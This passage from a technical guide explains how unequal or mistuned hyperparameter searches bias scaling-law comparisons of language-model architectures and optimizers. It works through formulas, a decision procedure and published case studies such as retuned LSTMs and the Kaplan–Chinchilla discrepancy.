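The slope depends on the excess as a proportion of the reducible loss. With 16 trials, that proportion is 4.9 per cent for the small model and 1.9 per cent for the large one, so the curve starts too high and falls too steeply. If the proportions were equal, the curve would shift up without changing its slope.

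If two curves start level and an error of 0.004 in the exponent makes one too steep, that curve has a false compute multiplier of about 1.5 after compute grows by seven powers of ten. The error in the exponent is larger on a short ladder. With four sizes from 4 to 34 million parameters, compute grows only 64-fold, and an excess of 5 per cent at the smallest size alone raises the fitted exponent by about 0.011. The same excess at the next size would raise it by only a third as much, because the ends of a ladder have the most influence on the slope.

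If two architectures are equally hard to tune, giving both the same number of trials steepens their scaling curves by about the same amount, so the difference between their exponents changes little. The comparison fails when one architecture is harder to tune, as post-norm transformers were, or when the experimenter compares a new exponent with a published one from a more thorough search.

Running more trials at the small sizes corrects most of the error with little extra compute. In this example, about 44 trials at 4 million parameters leave the same proportional excess as 16 trials at 134 million. All 44 together use about 4 per cent of the compute needed for one run of the larger model.

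### What an equal tuning budget can mean

The two architectures also need comparable searches. One option is to give each the same number of trials, but the winner can depend on that number. Dodge and colleagues ran 50 random trials of logistic regression (a simple linear classifier) and 50 of a convolutional neural network on a sentiment-classification task. Logistic regression had higher expected accuracy in searches of up to about 10 trials, but the convolutional network did better in longer ones.

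They recommend reporting the expected result of the best of k trials for every k up to the number actually run. This takes no extra training. For losses sorted from lowest to highest, the i-th of n trials gets the weight

((n - i + 1)/n)^k - ((n - i)/n)^k

Suppose five trials end with losses of 2.30, 2.31, 2.34, 2.40 and 2.55. The expected loss is 2.380 for one trial, 2.333 for the best of two and 2.306 for the best of five. The last figure is above the observed minimum of 2.30 because the method draws from the five results with replacement, so five draws may miss the best one.

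This estimator is biased, and *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (2020) criticized it. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2021), in *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum*, then compared three estimators by how often they led to the wrong choice between two models. The two biased estimators led to the fewest wrong choices.

The small number of trials is a bigger problem than the choice of estimator. *Show Your Work with Confidence* (Lourie, Cho and He, 2023) compared two text classifiers using different samples of 25 trials each. Whether one classifier, an LSTM, ever beat the other depended on the sample. The paper introduces confidence bands for best-of-k curves and tentatively suggests treating the evidence as strong only if the two bands are separate over a substantial part of the curve.

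Another option is to give both architectures the same tuning compute. In the sentiment experiment, a logistic regression took 1.6 seconds to train on an ordinary processor and a convolutional network took 39 seconds on a graphics card, so ten trials of the network took as long as about 250 of the logistic regression. When models differ in size, Lourie and colleagues recommend measuring tuning effort as the number of trials multiplied by the average compute per trial. Matching compute suits a developer who wants the best model within a fixed budget.

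If the claim is about tuned frontiers, the searches should instead end at about the same distance from their optima, however many trials that takes. The experimenter can set a tolerance before seeing any results, such as an estimated excess loss of 0.005 nats, and continue each search until it meets that tolerance.

A comparison can still be valid when the architectures have unequal tuning budgets. Dodge and colleagues point out that if the architecture with fewer trials wins, giving it more wouldn't change the conclusion. But a win for the architecture with more trials could be due to either the architecture or the extra tuning.

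### Tuned LSTMs overtake newer designs

An early language-modelling study showed how much this can matter. By 2017, several newer designs had lower published losses than the LSTM. Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017), in *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, retuned the LSTM and two of its rivals with an automatic tuner. One rival was the recurrent highway network, and the other was NAS, a design found by automated search. The results below are for the Penn Treebank, a small collection of text, and use perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per word:

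| Design | Earlier published result | After retuning, 24 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 69.0 (28 million parameters) | 58.3 |
| Recurrent highway network | 65.4 (24 million) | 62.2 |
| NAS | 64.0 (25 million) | 59.7 |

The LSTM went from 0.054 nats behind the highway network to 0.065 nats ahead. Melis and colleagues think the highway network improved less because its inventors had already tuned it more thoroughly than earlier researchers had tuned the LSTM.

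The searches were not perfectly equal either. The LSTM's figure is the best of three depths, while the researchers tried the highway network only with a depth of five and NAS only with a single layer. The LSTM beat the highway network at all three depths, so that lead doesn't depend on the extra tuning. But it scored 59.5 with one layer and 59.6 with two, almost level with NAS. The three designs were also close on a third dataset, made of Wikipedia text. The study therefore gives good evidence that the LSTM's apparent disadvantage came from poor tuning, and weaker evidence that the LSTM is the best of the three.

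The tuner needed about 1,500 trials for one of the LSTMs. A grid with five values for each of that LSTM's six settings would have taken 5^6, or 15,625, trials. The paper gives the figure as nearly 8,000, which is 6^5.

### Lucky seeds

The lowest loss in a search comes partly from good settings and partly from luck. Suppose ten configurations are equally good and their losses vary across random seeds with a standard deviation of 0.004 nats. The lowest of the ten losses will be, on average, about 0.006 nats below the configurations' expected loss. An architecture with more trials, or with more configurations near its optimum, has more chances at a lucky run.

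Melis and colleagues checked for this by retraining their best configurations with new seeds. The original validation results were about one standard deviation better than the average of the reruns. The seeds and small irregularities in the hardware's arithmetic together changed perplexity by about 0.4 on the Penn Treebank, and the researchers concluded that a difference of 1.0 was reliable. At a perplexity of 60, a difference of 1.0 is 0.017 nats.

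Fixing the seed removes little of the variation, because the arithmetic alone caused almost as much as the seed and the arithmetic together. *Small-Scale Experiments* used one fixed set of seeds throughout, so its lowest losses may also include some luck. This matters little for the large effects of tuning, but would matter for a difference of 0.005 nats between architectures.

The reruns should replace the original result, because averaging it in would keep part of its luck. Rerunning several leading configurations is best, since the winner may have come first only by luck.

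### Unequal ranges

Experience with an older architecture often lets the experimenter search a narrower range. Suppose the learning-rate range for a transformer covers two factors of ten around a known good value, while the range for a new design covers four. Half of the new design's trials go to learning rates that the transformer's search leaves out. At 4 million parameters with two effective hyperparameters, this doubles the new design's expected excess loss. With 64 trials, the disadvantage would be about 0.06 nats, twice the gap in the opening case.

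Identical ranges don't always solve this, and Dodge and colleagues doubt that any simple adjustment can account for years of experience with a popular model. A pilot search helps because the experimenter can then centre a range of similar width on each architecture's best region. If the pilot uses random search, the trials that fall inside the narrower range count towards the final search, because they are themselves random trials of that range.

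### The cost of searching large models

If training tokens grow in proportion to parameters, compute grows with the square of model size. One run with a billion parameters then costs as much as 64 runs at 134 million, 1,024 at 34 million or 65,536 at 4 million. The searches in the main experiment of *Small-Scale Experiments* show the effect:

| Parameters | Runs | Share of total compute |
|---|---|---|
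| 4 to 17 million | 2,560 | 4% |
| 34 million | 934 | 12% |
| 67 million | 128 | 7% |
| 134 million | 128 | 26% |
| 268 million | 64 | 52% |

Together, the searches use about as much compute as eight runs at a billion parameters. Running 64 trials at that size would take another eight times as much, and a comparison would need them for both architectures. Shorter searches are more acceptable for large models because they are less sensitive to their hyperparameters. But the experimenter should confirm that sensitivity also falls with size for the new architecture, since Lourie and colleagues found only a slight decline for post-norm transformers.

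## Choosing how much to retune when compute is limited

Few groups have enough compute for a full search at every size for two architectures, so many reuse some of the baseline's settings and search for the rest. ArchSpace, the testing platform built by Wang and colleagues, offers three levels of reuse. At each level, a new architecture is compared with a baseline that the developers have already tuned at 10^18, 3 × 10^18, 10^19, 3 × 10^19 and 10^20 FLOPs.

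Full reuse trains one model per budget, with the baseline's best model size, token count, learning rate and batch size. A size sweep trains four to six model sizes per budget, but takes the learning rate and batch size from the most similar baseline model. A tuned sweep also searches for the learning rate and batch size at every size.

| Level of reuse | Runs | Total compute in FLOPs |
|---|---|---|
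| Full reuse | 5 | 1.4 × 10^20 |
| Size sweep | 20 to 30 | 5.8 to 8.6 × 10^20 |
| Tuned sweep with a 4 × 4 grid | 320 to 480 | 0.9 to 1.4 × 10^22 |

The five budgets add up to 1.44 × 10^20 FLOPs, and the largest accounts for 69 per cent of that. The size sweep multiplies the total by the number of sizes, and the 4 × 4 grid multiplies it by a further 16. A tuned sweep uses as much compute as six to nine full runs of ArchSpace's billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model. These figures cover only the new architecture, so anyone who also needs a new baseline needs twice the compute.

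Runs that differ only in length can share the constant part of the learning-rate schedule. This saves about 24 per cent of the compute if a model is trained at all five budgets with the same settings.

### Which architecture each level favours

Full reuse favours the baseline, because every setting comes from a search on the baseline. If the new design's best model size differs from the baseline's, its measured loss will be higher than it could be. In the Qwen3.5 ladder, using the next size up or down instead of the best one raised the loss by 0.025 to 0.050 nats at 10^19 FLOPs and by 0.010 to 0.017 nats at 10^20. The baseline also benefits from luck, since its loss at each budget is the lowest of dozens of runs, while the new design is run only once.

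A size sweep removes the baseline's advantage in model size but not in learning rate or batch size. A tuned sweep is the fairest option, but its grid is centred on the baseline's predicted optimum. Four learning rates spaced by factors of two cover only a factor of 2.8 on either side of that centre, so the new design's best rate may lie outside the grid.

As with unequal numbers of trials, a clear win for the new architecture under full reuse is convincing, but a loss is not. The slope of its curve is less reliable in either case, because a handicap that shrinks as the models grow makes the curve too steep.

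Wang and colleagues have not tested the three levels against one another, but their published results allow a rough check, with Qwen3.5 as the baseline and OLMo3 as the new architecture. At all five compute budgets, the OLMo3 model closest to Qwen3.5's predicted best size also has the lowest loss of the OLMo3 models. At the three smallest budgets, the learning rate and batch size taken from Qwen3.5 are exactly OLMo3's best measured ones. At 3 × 10^19 FLOPs, the learning rate from Qwen3.5 is 1.5 times OLMo3's best measured value, which adds about 0.009 nats of loss according to the fitted formulas. At 10^20 FLOPs, both settings are twice OLMo3's best measured values, but the formulas predict almost no extra loss.

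Qwen3.5's loss is 0.03 to 0.05 nats lower than OLMo3's across the ladder, so full reuse would probably have ranked the two correctly but slightly exaggerated the gap. The result is encouraging for similar designs, but both searches used the same few learning rates, which made exact matches more likely.

### Poor learning-rate predictions with accurate losses

The formulas behind the tuned sweep predict losses much more accurately than learning rates or batch sizes. On average, the predicted best learning rate differed from the best measured one by 35 per cent for Qwen3.5 and 23 per cent for OLMo3. Predicted batch sizes were off by 21 and 27 per cent. The average error in predicted loss was only 0.25 and 0.27 per cent, and it stayed below 0.5 per cent in four test runs at up to ten times the largest budget.

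Both results can hold because the loss surface is flat near its minimum. At 10^20 FLOPs, the Qwen3.5 formula gives an excess loss of about 0.001 nats for a learning rate 35 per cent too high and 0.002 for one 35 per cent too low. Both are less than 0.1 per cent of the total loss.

The same flatness makes the best learning rate hard to find. If random seeds change the loss by about 0.004 nats, single runs can't reliably distinguish the best rate from one 1.8 times as high. The grid adds error because the best measured rate must be one of the four tested. When Wang and colleagues instead fitted a smooth surface to the losses to locate each optimum, the average errors in learning rate fell to 16.6 and 12.5 per cent.

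Flatness helps less when training runs much longer than it did in the ladder. Wang and colleagues trained a Qwen3.5 model with about a billion parameters on 150 billion tokens, or about 130 per parameter, compared with about 10 in the longest ladder run at that size. For a batch of 4 million tokens, the formula gave a learning rate of about 0.0008. The best of the 11 combinations tested used 0.003, about 3.6 times the prediction, and lowered the loss from 2.512 to 2.488. The formula had predicted that the higher rate would raise the loss by 0.012 nats.

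That improvement of 0.024 nats is just under 1 per cent of the loss, but 70 per cent of the gap between Qwen3.5 and OLMo3 at 10^20 FLOPs. Comparing the runs before the final decay would have led to the wrong choice, since the run at 0.0008 had the lowest loss of all 11 at that point and the highest after the decay. OLMo3 used the recipe tuned for Qwen3.5 and finished 0.050 nats behind, so part of that gap may also come from tuning.

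### The argument that adequate settings suffice

In *Farseer* (2025), a study of about 1,000 language models, Li and colleagues argue that scaling research needs appropriate hyperparameters rather than optimal ones, because they want to know how models perform under competent training. The loss is flat near good settings, so small tuning errors should not disturb the relationship between loss, model size and data. They set learning rate and batch size with their earlier formula, Step Law, and keep the aspect ratio and relative feed-forward width constant, at values within a broad region of nearly equal loss.

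This works well for predicting the loss of a single family. *Farseer*'s formula predicted the loss of a 25-billion-parameter model to within 0.47 per cent, although that model was several times larger than any used in the fit. But Li and colleagues also propose comparing families by their fitted surfaces, and there the tolerance has to be much smaller. Their plots of loss against shape mark levels 0.5 and 1 per cent above the minimum. On Qwen3.5's fitted curve at 10^20 FLOPs, such percentages translate as follows:

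| Difference in loss | In nats | Extra compute needed to make it up |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 per cent | 0.003 | 2 per cent |
| 0.5 per cent | 0.014 | 12 per cent |
| 1 per cent | 0.027 | 25 per cent |
| Gap between OLMo3 and Qwen3.5, 1.3 per cent | 0.034 | 32 per cent |

An excess of 0.5 per cent in only one family would therefore change the measured gap by about 40 per cent. The argument still holds if both families have about the same excess, or if the effect is several times larger than the likely error. Step Law's error of about 0.1 per cent would be small enough here, but a formula taken from a different architecture may have a larger error.

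### Cheaper ways to tune

One compromise is to search thoroughly once for each architecture and then scale the settings by rule, as in the particle-physics procedure. *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* used the best of 430 configurations for its reference model of 156 million parameters. Training 430 configurations of that size at 20 tokens per parameter would take about 1.3 × 10^21 FLOPs, roughly a tenth of the compute for a tuned sweep.

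Sharing one fitted rule between designs takes even less compute. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) fits power laws for learning rate and batch size to searches on models with 50 to 400 million parameters. It applies them to all the methods it compares, because the main feed-forward component is identical in its new design and the baseline. This reason is plausible, but the remaining components could still change the best settings.

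*Data-Efficient Scaling-Law Discovery for Recommendation Systems via Coupled Hyperparameter Scaling* (2026) tuned learning rate and batch size for three models, which improved their normalised entropy, a measure of prediction error, by up to 1.2 per cent over the default settings. The loss surfaces were smooth and close to having a single minimum, so the paper proposes using a fitted schedule instead of searching again for each new design. The schedule would have to fit each design well, because a 1.2 per cent gain is about as large as the gap between Qwen3.5 and OLMo3.

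A spot check can show whether reused settings are good enough. *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (2026) reuses the learning rate and weight decay tuned for single models when training ensembles, which combine several models' predictions. The paper tried raising and lowering each setting by a factor of √2 and concluded that retuning would bring little benefit.

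For comparing architectures, it is better to do the two check runs at half and twice the borrowed rate than at the borrowed rate divided and multiplied by √2, because the wider spacing gives a difference in loss that is easier to tell from random variation. If the borrowed rate is wrong by a factor of two, the Qwen3.5 formula predicts a difference of 0.027 nats between the two runs with the wider spacing and 0.013 nats with the narrower one.

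The check also gives an estimate of the excess loss. With L1 for the loss at half the borrowed rate, L2 at the borrowed rate and L3 at double, a parabola through the three points gives

excess = (L1 - L3)² / (8 × (L1 + L3 - 2 × L2))

For losses of 2.881, 2.882 and 2.896, the excess is 0.002 nats. If the lowest loss is at either end of the range of rates tested, the experimenter should test another rate beyond that end before trusting the estimate.

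### Dividing the trials between sizes

An experimenter who runs a search has to divide the trials between model sizes. Lourie and colleagues propose a method based on two quantities. The first is how quickly the excess loss from imperfect tuning shrinks with more trials. With M random trials and k effective hyperparameters, the expected excess loss falls roughly as M^(-2/k). Halving it takes 1.4 times as many trials if k is 1, twice as many if k is 2 and 2.8 times as many if k is 3. Small models tend to have more effective hyperparameters, so they need more trials.

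The other quantity is how much an error at each size affects the prediction. If the irreducible loss is known, an error near the middle of the ladder mostly moves the whole fitted line up or down, while an error at either end tilts it, and the effect of the tilt grows with distance beyond the data. For four evenly spaced sizes and a prediction one step beyond the largest, the errors have weights of -0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, from smallest size to largest. If the loss at the largest size is 1 per cent too high, so is the predicted loss. The same error at the smallest size lowers the prediction by 0.5 per cent.

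Lourie and colleagues then minimise the sum of the expected tuning errors, each multiplied by the absolute value of its weight w, for a given amount of compute. The best number of trials at each size is

M = (2wA / (kλc))^(k/(k + 2))

where c is the cost of one run, A describes how far typical trials are from the optimum, and λ is a constant that makes the total cost match the budget.

The right weights depend on the purpose of the experiment. Lourie and colleagues want to predict the loss of a larger model. A comparison of scaling exponents uses the weights for the slope, which are -0.3, -0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, so the smallest and largest sizes matter equally. The table applies the formula to both purposes. In this example, each step up in size quadruples the compute per run, and the two smaller sizes have two effective hyperparameters while the two larger ones have one. The total compute is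 enough for 16 trials at every size.

| Relative cost of a run | Trials for predicting a larger model's loss | Trials for measuring the slope |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 153 | 170 |
| 4 | 1 | 49 |
| 16 | 18 | 13 |
| 64 | 14 | 12 |

For either purpose, this division cuts the weighted sum of tuning errors by about two thirds compared with 16 trials at every size. Most of the reduction comes from extra trials at the smallest size, which take about an eighth of the compute.

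Running only one trial for the second row is risky. Its weight is zero only because the prediction is exactly one step beyond the ladder; at two steps it would be -0.1. In practice the irreducible loss is also unknown, and the middle points help estimate it by showing how much the curve bends, so they should get at least a modest search.

The method also requires the experimenter to guess k at each size before starting, which is hard for a new architecture. Lourie and colleagues have not yet run an experiment designed this way, so the savings remain theoretical.

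### A decision procedure

The right amount of tuning depends on how much the architectures differ, how small an effect the experimenter wants to detect, and how much compute is available. The numbers below are for a ladder like ArchSpace's.

1. **Set a tolerance.** Decide on the smallest compute saving worth detecting and convert it to nats. At 10^20 FLOPs, a 10 per cent difference in compute is worth about 0.012 nats. Allowing tuning errors to account for a quarter of that gives a tolerance of 0.003.

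2. **Choose a starting level.** If the new design changes only a small component, start with full reuse. If it changes the attention mechanism, the connections between layers or the compute per token, start with a size sweep. If it uses a different kind of layer or needs a different optimizer, give it its own search at the smaller sizes.

3. **Check the learning rate.** Train the new design at half and double the chosen rate, at one small and one large budget. At 10^18 and 3 × 10^19 FLOPs, these four runs cost less than half as much as full reuse. Compare the estimated excess loss with the tolerance. If random variation is as large as the tolerance, repeat the runs with new seeds.

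4. **Add tuning where the check fails.** If the excess is too large only at the small budget, run the tuned sweep at the three smallest budgets, which costs a tenth of the full one. If it is also too large at the large budget, tune both ends of the ladder and give the middle a smaller search.

5. **Shorten the ladder if compute runs out.** Dropping the 10^20 budget cuts the cost of a tuned sweep by 69 per cent. The shorter ladder gives a less precise slope, but the losses at the remaining budgets are still comparable. If even that is too expensive, present the result as a comparison of two recipes.

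Measuring a difference in loss below about 0.005 nats also requires repeated runs, however good the settings are. If the loss has a standard deviation of 0.004 nats across seeds, it takes eight runs of each architecture to reduce the standard error of the difference to 0.002 nats.

The experimenter can stop early if the new design already has a clearly lower loss under full reuse and the claim is only about loss at the tested budgets. A claim about the new design's scaling exponent requires the checks at both ends, whichever design is ahead.

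## How mistuning creates or hides a difference in scaling

Uneven tuning along a ladder distorts the measured exponent, and the frontier formula gives the size of the error. Let R = A(C/C0)^-g be the reducible loss on the tuned frontier, and let d be the excess loss of the recipe. The measured loss is then

E + R + d = E + R × (1 + d/R)

On logarithmic axes, R gives a straight line with slope -g, and the factor 1 + d/R bends or tilts it. Between two budgets C1 and C2, the measured exponent is

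g - [ln(1 + d2/R2) - ln(1 + d1/R1)] / ln(C2/C1)

If the excess is the same fraction of the reducible loss R at both budgets, the bracket is zero and the exponent is correct. The measured exponent is too small if that fraction grows with compute and too large if it shrinks. R falls as compute grows, so an excess flattens the curve if it stays at 0.02 nats or shrinks more slowly than R.

A well-tuned model could reach the mistuned model's loss with less compute. With L for the loss on the tuned frontier, the mistuned model appears to need

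(1 + excess/(L - E))^(1/g)

times as much compute as it should. Since 1/g is usually between 5 and 10, small errors become large ones. With g = 0.15, an excess of 1 per cent of the reducible loss looks like a 7 per cent difference in compute.

### A false difference between identical architectures

Suppose an experimenter trains two copies of the same architecture, with an irreducible loss of 1.80 nats, a reducible loss of 1.60 at 10^18 FLOPs and an exponent of 0.15. Both start with the best learning rate at 10^18. The experimenter retunes the first copy at every budget and keeps the small model's learning rate for the second. The best rate falls steadily until, at 10^20 FLOPs, the old one is 2.8 times too high. With the sensitivity that ArchSpace measured for Qwen3.5, applied at every size, the results are:

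| Compute | Loss of the retuned copy | Excess loss of the other copy | Apparent compute multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^18 | 3.400 | 0 | 1.000 |
| 3.2 × 10^18 | 3.146 | 0.0008 | 1.004 |
| 10^19 | 2.933 | 0.0033 | 1.020 |
| 3.2 × 10^19 | 2.753 | 0.0077 | 1.055 |
| 10^20 | 2.602 | 0.0143 | 1.125 |

The second copy seems to need 12.5 per cent more compute at 10^20 FLOPs, and its exponent comes out at about 0.146. Its multiplier rises along the ladder, which is usually a sign that the rival has a better exponent. Extending the two lines to 10^25 FLOPs would put the copies a factor of 1.5 apart.

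The mistuning is hard to detect from the shape of the curve. On logarithmic axes, the mistuned losses stay within 0.005 nats of the best straight line, which is about as much as losses vary between random seeds.

Other patterns of excess loss distort the same curve in different ways:

| Excess at 10^18 | Excess at 10^20 | Measured exponent | Multiplier at 10^18 | Multiplier at 10^20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
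| 0.032 (2 per cent of reducible loss) | 0.016 (2 per cent) | 0.150 | 1.14 | 1.14 |
| 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.147 | 1.09 | 1.18 |
| 0.030 | 0.020 | 0.149 | 1.13 | 1.18 |
| 0.080 | 0.008 | 0.158 | 1.38 | 1.07 |

In the last row, the small models are badly tuned and the large ones are tuned almost correctly. The mistuned copy has a higher loss at every budget tested, but its curve is steeper, so extrapolating both lines would put its loss below the well-tuned copy's beyond about 3 × 10^20 FLOPs. All these figures assume that the loss floor is known. If the experimenter fits a separate floor to each curve, part of the excess loss can end up in the fitted floor instead.

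### Looped and growing transformers

Chen and colleagues designed their study of transformer variants around this problem. Their networks have three groups of layers: a prelude that reads the input, a core that can run several times, and a coda that produces the output. Before each run of the core and again before the coda, a boundary operator replaces the running total h with

Norm(h) + αe

Here Norm rescales h to a standard size, e is the output of the prelude, and α is a weight chosen by tuning. In a standard transformer, the running total grows as each layer adds to it, so each later layer changes it proportionally less. Rescaling gives later layers more influence.

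Some variants run the core twice, either with the same parameters both times (looped) or with separate parameters for each pass (untied). Growing variants go from two passes to four partway through training, either by repeating the same core more often or by copying its layers and training the copies separately.

The researchers trained eight ladders up to about 10^20 FLOPs and fitted a recipe to each architecture in four stages:

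1. They tuned a small model, nominally eight layers deep, on a billion tokens. They swept one setting at a time, kept any value that lowered the loss by at least 0.001, and went through the whole list twice.
2. They trained five model sizes at each of five compute budgets to find the best number of tokens per parameter.
3. For growing models, they varied the moment of the switch at fixed compute.
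4. They swept the learning rate at nominal depths of eight to ten layers and fitted a power law in the number of parameters.

The architectures needed quite different settings. The standard transformer did best with 40 warmup steps and an initial scale of 0.007 for its token table. The version with the boundary operator did best with no warmup and a scale of 0.113. The learning rate fell as N^-0.8 for the standard transformer and N^-0.6 for the version with the operator.

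With these recipes, the compute multipliers over the standard transformer were:

| Design | At 10^18 FLOPs | At 10^20 FLOPs |
|---|---|---|
| Deeper standard transformer | 1.08 | 1.08 |
| Boundary operator, one pass | 1.12 | 1.25 |
| Boundary operator, two untied passes | 1.19 | 1.34 |
| Boundary operator, growing from two untied passes to four | 1.30 | 1.55 |

Looping itself didn't improve the exponent. The untied models stayed ahead of their looped counterparts by a nearly constant factor of 1.06 to 1.08 without growth and 1.14 to 1.16 with it. The rising multipliers came from the boundary operator and from growth.

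The differences in exponent are small. The untied growing model had an exponent of 0.1168, against 0.1113 for the standard transformer. On a second collection of text, the exponents were 0.1146 and 0.1095. The similar gap is good evidence against a lucky fit, but it doesn't rule out a tuning error, because each model used the same settings on both collections.

#### Opposite errors from reusing a recipe

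When Chen and colleagues reused the standard transformer's settings for the one-pass operator model, its loss at the smallest tuned size rose by 0.0078 nats, which cut its lead from 0.022 nats to 0.014. Across model sizes, its advantage became a constant multiplier, so reusing the settings hid the change in exponent.

The operator's multiplier rises by a factor of 1.25/1.12, or about 1.12, along the ladder. With an exponent of 0.11, the formula for the apparent multiplier implies that an extra excess loss of only 1.2 per cent of the reducible loss at the top of the ladder would cancel the whole rise. If the reducible loss there is about 1 nat, that is 0.012 nats.

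Holding each architecture's own settings constant across sizes had the opposite effect, favouring the looped and growing models. With constant settings, the best learning rate fell as about N^-0.78 for the standard transformer and N^-0.58 for the looped one. A rate left unchanged from 210 million to 1.4 billion parameters becomes 4.4 times too high for the standard transformer and 3.0 times too high for the looped model. If both are equally sensitive to this error, the standard transformer's excess loss is nearly twice as large, and its scaling curve flattens more.

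Copying settings from one architecture to another thus hid a real difference, while copying them from small models to large ones exaggerated it. An experimenter who does both can't assume that the errors cancel.

The operator's advantage also depended on the rule for dividing the layers. It kept growing when the prelude, core and coda grew in proportion, but peaked and then declined when the prelude was fixed at one layer and the coda at two.

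The remaining tuning error is probably smaller than the reported effects. Scaling the weight decay or an output multiplier as well as the learning rate changed the standard transformer's compute multiplier by at most 3 per cent, compared with the 12 per cent rise for the operator. The learning-rate rule is a little less certain, because the researchers fitted it over a 1.6-fold range of parameter counts and applied it over a much wider one. They also kept the batch size at 524,288 tokens throughout, so the smallest standard transformer trained for only about 1,100 steps. This could make all the curves too steep, and would distort the comparison if large batches hurt some designs more than others.

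#### What the fixed aspect ratio leaves open

In the main ladders, the width is 128 times the nominal depth. This isn't the best ratio for the standard transformer, since a deeper version, with a ratio of about 93 at the smallest tuned size, needed 8 per cent less compute. The untied two-pass model executes as many layers as this deeper transformer, at the same width, so comparing the two isolates the effect of the operator at a better ratio of width to depth. The two-pass model's multiplier over the deeper transformer still rises, from about 1.10 to 1.24.

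But the rise depends on how width and depth change as the models grow. With a ratio of 64, the one-pass operator model lost its growing advantage. When Chen and colleagues held the depth at 11 executed layers and increased only the width, the untied model's advantage over the standard one became constant. They conclude that the operator matters more as networks get deeper, which fits its purpose. Another possible explanation is that each shape rule leaves the two designs with different amounts of excess loss.

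A separate shape search for each design near both ends of the ladder would help to distinguish these explanations. According to the tolerance formula in *Neural Scaling Universality*, an aspect ratio wrong by a factor of about 1.6 adds 1.2 per cent to the reducible loss if half of that loss depends on model size. An error of that size in only one design at the top of the ladder could create or cancel the operator's exponent gain. The published evidence therefore supports a better exponent for networks that grow along this path, but it does not establish that the exponent is better when every shape setting is optimized.

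A growing model reached 7.4 billion parameters using eight times the compute of the largest run used to fit its curve. It ended 0.03 nats below the loss the curve predicted, which provides some reassurance about growth. But the claimed multiplier of 1.8 at that budget still relies on an extrapolated curve for the standard transformer.

### The Kaplan and Chinchilla disagreement

An older dispute shows that training settings can change a scaling law even when the architecture is almost the same. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues found that the best model size grew with training compute C as C^0.88, or as C^0.73 after a correction for batch size. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues found an exponent of about 0.5. These exponents describe the best parameter count rather than the loss, but poor tuning of small models affects both.

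Hoffmann and colleagues suspected the learning-rate schedule. Kaplan and colleagues had used one long schedule for all their runs, so short runs ended before the rate had fallen. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, tested this and other explanations with more than 900 training runs on models of 5 to 901 million parameters. They first reproduced the older result, then corrected one feature at a time:

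| Setup | Exponent of the best model size | Best tokens per parameter across budgets |
|---|---|---|
| Settings close to those of Kaplan and colleagues | 0.84 | 8 to 1,536 |
| Also counting the output layer's compute | 0.71 | 9 to 232 |
| Also shortening the warmup for small models | 0.60 | 7 to 50 |
| Also matching the learning-rate decay to each run | 0.57 | 10 to 39 |
| Tuned learning rate, batch size and β2, without decay | 0.50 | 14 to 16 |

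For a hundredfold increase in compute, the recommended model is 47 times as large under the first exponent and 10 times as large under the last. The suspected cause was a decay that didn't match the length of each run, but correcting this moved the exponent by only 0.03.

The original warmup lasted about 1.6 billion tokens at every size. At small budgets, the best run was no longer than the warmup, so the learning rate never reached its intended value. Small models needed extra tokens to get past the warmup, which made even smaller models look best at small budgets. Batches of half a million tokens caused a similar problem because they left the smallest models with only a few hundred steps.

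Shortening the warmup and tuning the optimizer each lowered the loss by up to 0.5 nats at the lowest budgets but made little difference at the highest. Mistuning that mainly raises the loss at low budgets steepens the loss curve, as in the last row of the table of excess losses above. But Porian and colleagues found that the original loss curve and the fully corrected one almost coincided. The older method left out the output layer, which, when included, makes up over 90 per cent of the counted parameters in the smallest model and about 8 per cent in the largest. Small models therefore appeared to use much less compute than they did, which nearly offset the effect of their high losses on the curve. The method's recommended model sizes were still badly wrong.

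Of the loss curves that Porian and colleagues fitted, only the one from the tuned experiment extrapolated well. They suggest that a predictable trend indicates good settings. Checking for such a trend should catch errors of half a nat at one end of a ladder, but probably not the 0.0143 nats in the example with identical architectures.

Large models still need tuning when the architectures being compared have similar losses. In a model with 901 million parameters, doubling the best learning rate tested raised the loss from 2.943 to 2.964, and halving it raised the loss to 2.947. Halving the batch size raised the loss to 2.970. These increases are small compared with half a nat, but two of them, 0.021 and 0.027, are larger than the whole excess in the example.

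### The same problem in optimizer comparisons

Optimizers are a useful parallel because researchers also compare them across model sizes, and each has its own best settings. AdamW scales each parameter's update separately, while newer optimizers such as Muon, SOAP and Shampoo treat a layer's weights as a matrix and account for relationships between the weights. Published speedups over AdamW have often been between 1.4x and 2x.

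Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, found that many of these claims relied on a weak baseline. In a widely copied recipe for a model with about 100 million parameters, tuning AdamW's learning rate alone made training up to twice as fast. They then compared eleven optimizers, including AdamW, on models with 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters. For six combinations of model size and training length, they tuned every setting, and for six more, they tuned only the settings whose best values changed with scale. For the largest model, they extrapolated those values with fitted formulas.

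No optimizer was more than 1.4 times as fast as tuned AdamW, and Muon's speedup shrank to about 1.1 times at 1.2 billion parameters. Using the same settings for every optimizer would have distorted the results, because the best weight decay, for example, was about 0.6 for Lion and 0.1 for AdamW.

Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, reached a different conclusion with almost the same model shapes. They tuned each optimizer on a model with 190 million parameters, derived a version of muP for it, and made the weight decay inversely proportional to the width. Muon, SOAP and Shampoo then stayed about 1.4 times as efficient as AdamW up to 1.4 billion parameters. When they kept the learning rate and weight decay the same at every size, the advantage disappeared quickly as the models grew.

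Applying AdamW's rule to Muon did almost as much damage. Unlike AdamW's, Muon's learning rate for hidden layers can stay the same in wider models if their proportions don't change. As the width grew from 512 to 1,536, AdamW's rule cut Muon's rate to a third of the recommended value. When weight decay also followed AdamW's rule, the speedup at 1.4 billion parameters fell below 1.1. Wen and colleagues found a similar speedup, though they had fitted separate formulas for Muon.

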